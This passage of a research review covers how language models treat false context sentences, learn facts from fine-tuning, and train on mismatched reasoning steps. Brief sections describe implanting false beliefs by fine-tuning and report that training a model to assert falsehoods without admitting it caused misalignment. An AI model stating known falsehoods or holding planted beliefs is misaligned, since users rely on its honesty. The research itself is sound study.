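Instruction tuning made all three models 41 to 50 points less likely to repeat a false sentence given without evidence, but had far less effect when the falsehood came with evidence. Pandere and colleagues interpret this as scepticism towards unsupported claims.

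The base models may just be continuing a pattern. The short prompt repeats its own opening words, so a model trained to continue text could copy "basketball" whether or not it treats the sentence as information. The longer passage differs from the short prompt in its evidence, but it also repeats the false answer three to five times and ends with a question. The experiment can't show which of these differences made the tuned models follow the passage. It used no chat templates, so the template effect that Wang, Bai and colleagues found can't be the cause. Most of the facts were about athletes and their sports.

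Pandere and colleagues also identified attention heads that help produce the prompt's answer. Each layer contains several of these heads, which perform self-attention in parallel with different weights. Disabling the five heads that most favoured the prompt's answer made the base models give the false answer to the short prompts 31 to 83 percentage points less often. Disabling five random heads from the same half of the network changed the rate by 3 points or less on average. Mostly the same heads mattered before and after instruction tuning, so tuning seems to have adjusted how strongly they act without replacing them.

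Models can also be trained to resist false documents. In *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), a model answered 25.8% of a set of questions correctly without documents, but only 8.1% with misleading ones. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and included answers it had given without seeing the documents. Its accuracy with misleading documents rose to 37.3%, compared with 19.7% after standard reinforcement learning with documents in every prompt.

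### How often do larger models accept a false sentence?

Jeripity Venkata tested five much larger models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. The models first answered each question without help, then received the same question after one false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (the film's director was Gus Trikonis). In a third condition, the model's first answer stayed in the conversation, and the user presented the false sentence as a new source that contradicted that answer.

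| Model | Correct without help | Accepted the false sentence | Accepted it after answering first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 84.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 85.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 53.4 |

GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer even on questions it had answered correctly by itself. It got 279 questions right without help and failed to adopt the false answer on only 7 of the 450. Even if all 7 were among those it had got right, it gave up a correct answer on 272 of the 279, or 97%. Accepting a document is reasonable for a reader who doesn't know the answer, and the models got many of the questions wrong without help. But ignorance can't explain GPT-5.5's result, because its accuracy depended on the supplied sentence being true.

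Most of the models were more likely to resist the false sentence if they had already answered the question, especially on well-known subjects. After answering, GPT-5.5 accepted the false sentence for 94.6% of the questions about the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 71.0% of those about the most-viewed ones. (The paper's discussion section mistakenly gives 94.6% for the well-known facts.) The instructions had an even larger effect, in line with Sun and colleagues' results on task dependence. GPT-5.5 gave the false answer only 6% of the time when told to use its own knowledge.

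The rates may be somewhat too high, because Jeripity Venkata scored responses by searching for the names in them. This method could count a response that mentions the false name only to reject it. GPT-5.5's very low rates when it was told to use its own knowledge suggest that this didn't happen often with that model.

These results make it very unlikely that such models treat relevant and random text alike. When a sentence named a different director, GPT-5.5 switched to that name on almost every question it had answered correctly, and an unrelated passage names no director to switch to. The direct evidence on random documents comes from smaller models released in 2023 and 2024. Under the best prompt, they lost less than 3 points when 14 random passages came first and the right one came directly before the question, the position that had worked best for Llama 2. The larger models still need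 to be tested on the same questions with the right passage, with a random passage in its place, and with no passage.

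## What does a model take from the text it is fine-tuned on?

Fine-tuning can teach a model to repeat new facts, but the model often can't use them for anything else. It learns facts much better from questions and answers than from articles.

Researchers have also tested training text that contains worked reasoning, using a control much like random knowledge. They paired each problem with the steps for a different problem. Small models trained on these mismatched steps solved mazes about as well as models trained on the right steps. But mismatched steps did no better than no steps at all on grade-school maths, or on mazes with a larger pre-trained model.

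### Recall and application

Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, taught five models 126 facts about recent events, such as the 2024 US presidential election and a cricket World Cup. They turned every fact into four training tasks: answering a question, filling in a blank, translating the fact from French into English, and converting it into JSON, a format for structured data. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each task.

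They then asked direct questions, which can be answered with the fact itself, and generic questions, which require the fact in a wider context. For example, one fact was that India beat South Africa by 7 runs in the World Cup final. The direct question was who won that final, and the generic question was which teams lost recent finals by the smallest margins. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across the five models.

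| Fine-tuning task | Direct questions | Generic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 53 | 24 |
| Filling in blanks | 34 | 15 |
| Converting to JSON | 20 | 16 |
| Translating | 16 | 12 |

Before fine-tuning, the four models with published baselines answered 2% to 16% of the direct questions correctly, so translating the facts taught them very little. The paper's text gives 48% for direct questions after question-answer training, which doesn't match its scores for the individual models.

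Jan and colleagues attribute the differences to how deeply each task makes a model engage with the text. A simpler explanation is that translation and JSON conversion put the fact in the input, where the model can copy it and gains little by storing it. To answer a question or fill in a blank, the model has to produce something the input lacks. A result in *Believe It or Not* (2025) fits this explanation. False facts implanted by fine-tuning on invented chats took hold less well when training covered only the assistant's replies, which is the usual practice, than when the model also had to predict the user's messages.

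The drop from direct to generic questions is harder to interpret. Jan and colleagues take it as evidence that the models had not integrated the facts with their other knowledge. But listing the narrowest defeats also requires the scores of earlier finals, which a small model may not know. The generic questions have no baseline either.

Larger models retained more. After question-answer training, the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights correctly answered 38% of the direct questions, and the one with 72 billion answered 72%. Translation remained the worst task at every size, though its scores rose from 13% to 34%.

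Tian and Rizoiu give a starker example of facts that a model can only repeat. In a side experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 800 false examples per fact. The model then gave the false answer to all 55 direct prompts, even the 11 that included the true fact. But it answered 10 of 11 reversed questions and 9 of 11 multiple-choice questions correctly, and it rejected all 11 false statements when asked to judge them.

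### Which facts and formats work best

In Jan and colleagues' experiment, question-answer training had the advantage of resembling the test. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, separated the effect of the training format from the effect of resembling the test. They trained nearly 700 versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 and gave each one six kinds of test. They invented the facts, for example that a referee called Gotthard Dietrich issued 317 yellow cards, and used about 10,000 characters of training text for each fact.

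Models generally did best when the test resembled the training text, but this only partly explains why training on questions and answers worked better. When the test was to fill a gap in a Wikipedia-style article, models trained on questions and answers still beat models trained on such articles. Articles were among the worst training formats on every test. In a separate trial, Gemini fine-tuned on 259 real Wikipedia articles about events in 2024 answered only 11% of questions about them correctly.

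Numbers were harder to learn than other facts. The models usually got the order of magnitude right but not the exact number, such as 912 instead of 578 for the number of donors to a campaign. Accuracy also fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, although the training text grew in proportion.

The models did worst when they had to use a fact while reasoning about something else. For example, one question asks how many members of the Australian parliament a diplomat could realistically meet in four years, and the relevant fact is that an invented diplomat met 107. Training on worked examples of such questions helped, but scores remained fairly low. Zhao and colleagues kept only questions that Gemini answered correctly five times out of five with the information in its prompt, so the questions were not too hard. The facts were much less useful when they were in the model's weights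 instead of the prompt.

### Predicting which facts will generalise

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, looked for a property of a model's existing knowledge that predicts whether the model can build on it. They took a relation the model had already encountered, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, for example "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then taught the model that the emblem of Paris in a certain novel shows a crab, without mentioning continents, and tested whether it would also assign a crab to Munich.

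They did this for 70 relations in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, but its accuracy on new places, people or companies varied greatly between relations.

The best predictor was how easily a simple probe could read the original answer from the model's vectors before fine-tuning. The probe condenses the vector for a name like "Paris" into 16 numbers, $\mathbf{z}$, and computes

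$$\text{probabilities of the answers} = \text{softmax}(W\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b})$$

where $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are learned weights and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probe is linear, which means that it can only add up weighted numbers before comparing the totals. If it predicts the continent well for places it wasn't trained on, the model's vectors group places by continent in a simple way.

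The probe's accuracy correlated with generalisation at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model, while recall of the original facts correlated at only 0.63 to 0.74. Squared, these figures mean that the probe accounts for 76% to 85% of the variation between relations, and recall for 40% to 55%. The probe's correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for recall, the number of answers, the number of training examples and how often the names appear in a large body of text.

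This is a correlation, and they didn't test whether making a relation easier to read would improve generalisation. But Dai and colleagues improved their models' ability to combine facts by changing where in the network the facts were available, so it is plausible that a fact's internal form affects how the model uses it.

None of these three studies compared fine-tuning on the right facts with fine-tuning on random or false ones. Jan and colleagues taught only true facts. Zhao and colleagues taught invented facts in their main experiment and real ones in the Wikipedia trial, and Mehri and Schütze's labels are arbitrary by design. The missing comparison matters less here than it would for ERNIE, because a model could not learn who won the cricket final from random facts. A control would still be useful for Jan and colleagues' results, because fine-tuning on questions about other events would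 show how much of the gain comes from learning to give the kind of answer the test accepts.

### Side effects of surprising and false text

A model can also pick up a word from its training text and use it where it doesn't belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, inserted 1,320 short texts into training, one per experiment. The texts ranged from true facts to words in random order, and each contained one of 12 keywords. One text associated joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, the model also suggested vermilion as a colour for polluted water and human skin.

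They measured this leakage by the average of

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword})}$$

over unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as other questions about colours. Of the measures they tried, the best predictor of leakage was the probability that the model had given the keyword in its text before training. Keywords with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 tended to leak, and more predictable ones hardly did. What matters on this measure is how surprising the text is to the model, which is not the same as whether it is true.

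*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares true and false text more directly by fine-tuning a model on true and false versions of 12 news events for which it strongly preferred the true outcome. Training the model to give the false outcome without admitting it was false caused misalignment, meaning behaviour that developers don't want. The paper also notes that a true update that contradicts what a model has learned looks the same to the model as a false one.

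### Steps from the wrong maze

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often train them on worked solutions. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether the steps have to belong to the problem. The task was to find a route through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid, given the walls, start and goal.

The steps came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly explores the cell $n$ with the lowest value of

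$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of moves from the start to that cell and $h(n)$ is the number of moves from there to the goal if there were no walls. The training text lists every cell that A* considers or explores, with both numbers, and then gives the route.

For the mismatched version, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the searches among the mazes, so each maze came with a correct search of a different maze, followed by its own correct route. A third version had no steps. They trained models with about 380 million weights from scratch on 500,000 mazes and tested them on 1,000 mazes of each type.

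One training set contains "Wilson" mazes, which have no loops, so there is only one route between any two cells. The other contains "random walls" mazes, which can have several routes. The table shows the percentage of test mazes for which the model gave a valid route.

| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal (no loops) | Depth-first (no loops) | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no steps | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
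| Wilson, right steps | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, mismatched steps | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, right steps | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, mismatched steps | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

When trained on Wilson mazes, the models given correct steps and mismatched steps scored similarly on all the mazes without loops, and both scored far better than the model given no steps. The model trained on mismatched steps also solved some caves, which were not in its training data, while the model trained on correct steps solved none.

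When trained on random walls, the mismatched model did better on all five types, with its largest leads on caves and random walls. When the researchers repeated the training from different starting weights, its lead on random walls shrank from 33 points to 22, but it was still ahead on every type. They don't report a model trained on random walls without steps, so it is unclear whether either kind of step helped there.

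The mismatched models never wrote a valid search. They wrote steps that fitted some other maze, then often gave the right route for the maze they were given. The steps in their training text contained no information about the route, so the models could learn to ignore the steps' content, much as ERNIE could learn to ignore random entities.

It is less clear why training on irrelevant steps beats training on no steps by more than 70 points on Wilson mazes. The shuffled searches are still correct searches of real mazes, so they can teach a model which cells are neighbours and how coordinates change with each move. They also add a lot of training text. Writing more tokens may also give the model more computation before it answers. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the steps act like extra prompt text that makes the right answer more likely. Training on steps that contain no information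 about mazes would help to separate these explanations.

Valmeekam and colleagues also mismatched only some of the steps, in a smaller training set of 50,000 Wilson mazes. The models solved 64.7% of the test mazes with a quarter of the steps mismatched and 60.0% with three quarters mismatched, but did better when all were mismatched. They concluded that it matters more for steps to be consistent than correct. In other words, a model can't rely on steps that are sometimes wrong, but it can't safely ignore them either if some are right.

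### Steps from the wrong maths problem

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on artificial grade-school maths problems and got a different result. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of organs in each manatee, and the model must work out the number of organs per marsh. They trained models with 124 million weights from scratch on problems that take up to 15 operations and tested them on problems that take up to 23.

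All the arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. Zero is an unusually common answer, so a model that always answered zero would score about 15%. The shuffled rows in the table use steps for the right problem, but the researchers scrambled the words and numbers in the first 10% or 30% of the sentences.

| Steps in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
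|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right steps | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Steps from another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No steps | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The mismatched steps brought no benefit within the training range. The model with mismatched steps solved 82% of the problems, a result Puduppully and colleagues emphasise, but the model without steps solved 88%. On problems with 8 to 11 operations, the mismatched steps lowered accuracy by 16 to 22 points. The overall gap was smaller because both models solved nearly all the problems with up to four operations, which make up almost half of this test, and on the hardest problems both scored little better than always answering zero.

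The shuffled steps helped, even though none of the text these models wrote passed an automatic check. This doesn't show that the content of the steps is unimportant, because the later steps remained intact and belonged to the right problem, and accuracy fell as the researchers shuffled more steps.

Even the model trained only on correct steps sometimes reached the right answer through invalid ones. This happened in 0.5% of its correct answers on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% on problems with 23. The model may still have used its own working in these cases. In 353 of the 750 cases with 23 operations, the error didn't change the answer, for instance because the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero.

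Puduppully and colleagues suggest that mazes differ from maths because an unfamiliar maze still has the same grid, while a harder maths problem needs a longer chain of calculations. A maze route is also a long sequence, so a model can do some of the work while writing it, whereas the answer to a maths problem is a single number.

### Models that were already pre-trained

Knowledge injection usually starts from a pre-trained model, so the most relevant maze result is in Valmeekam and colleagues' appendix. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the steps written in ordinary English.

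| Steps in fine-tuning | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| No steps | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Right steps | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Mismatched steps | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The benefit of mismatched steps did not carry over to this model. Fine-tuning without steps did at least as well as fine-tuning with mismatched steps on four of the five types, and 23 points better on caves. Right steps added 21 points on depth-first mazes. The paper describes these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones because mismatched steps greatly improved on the model before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning without steps is the fairer comparison.

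A companion study is closer to knowledge injection because its steps contain quoted facts. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned pre-trained models with 1 and 1.7 billion weights to answer questions about a passage. The right steps gave the type of question and quoted the relevant fact from the passage, while the wrong steps gave another type and an irrelevant fact, followed by the correct final answer. One model trained on wrong steps quoted a sentence about a man's job at a Royal Air Force college, then correctly answered that he had worked for the History Museum of Armenia. Training on wrong steps did not consistently lower accuracy. However, the passage was in the prompt, so the model could find the answer there, as BERT could in Cao and colleagues' tests with a supplied document.

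Worked solutions that are only partly wrong can also be good training material. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that models improved after training on a stronger model's solutions even when every solution ended in a wrong answer, and suggests that many of the steps were valid. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), changing 70% of the digits in worked solutions lowered average accuracy by only 4.3 points, to 62%, but changing all of them lowered it to 2.7%.

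In the nearest counterpart to noise injection, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (*Regularization Through Reasoning*, 2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Mistral model to rate conversations from 1 to 5. Adding a written explanation to each training example reduced the model's error on new conversations, and so did adding certain kinds of random words. Without explanations, this error often began to rise after one pass through the data, a sign of overfitting, so Shah and colleagues propose that the extra text acts as regularisation. But the random words overlapped with the vocabulary of the real explanations, so they may have given the model some information about the ratings.

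### How far the parallel with random facts goes

The tests with mismatched steps and random facts both keep the form of the extra material but break its match with the example. Equal scores with matched and mismatched material mean different things in the two cases. A maze's description contains everything needed to solve it, so even the right steps add no information, only calculations that the model might be able to do without writing them down. A fact about Bob Dylan, by contrast, can add information missing from the sentence. The maze model also writes its own steps at test time, while ERNIE receives its entities from outside.

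As with random facts, a model trained on mismatched steps can learn to ignore them. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) avoids this problem in one test by keeping the weights fixed. In models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, it replaces the reasoning steps with steps of similar length from another problem, then measures the probability of the original answer. On average, the swap lowered that probability for every model tested. The drop could overstate how much the models needed their own steps, because the replacement steps may have pushed them towards the other problem's answer. But it shows that their answers were sensitive to what the steps stated.
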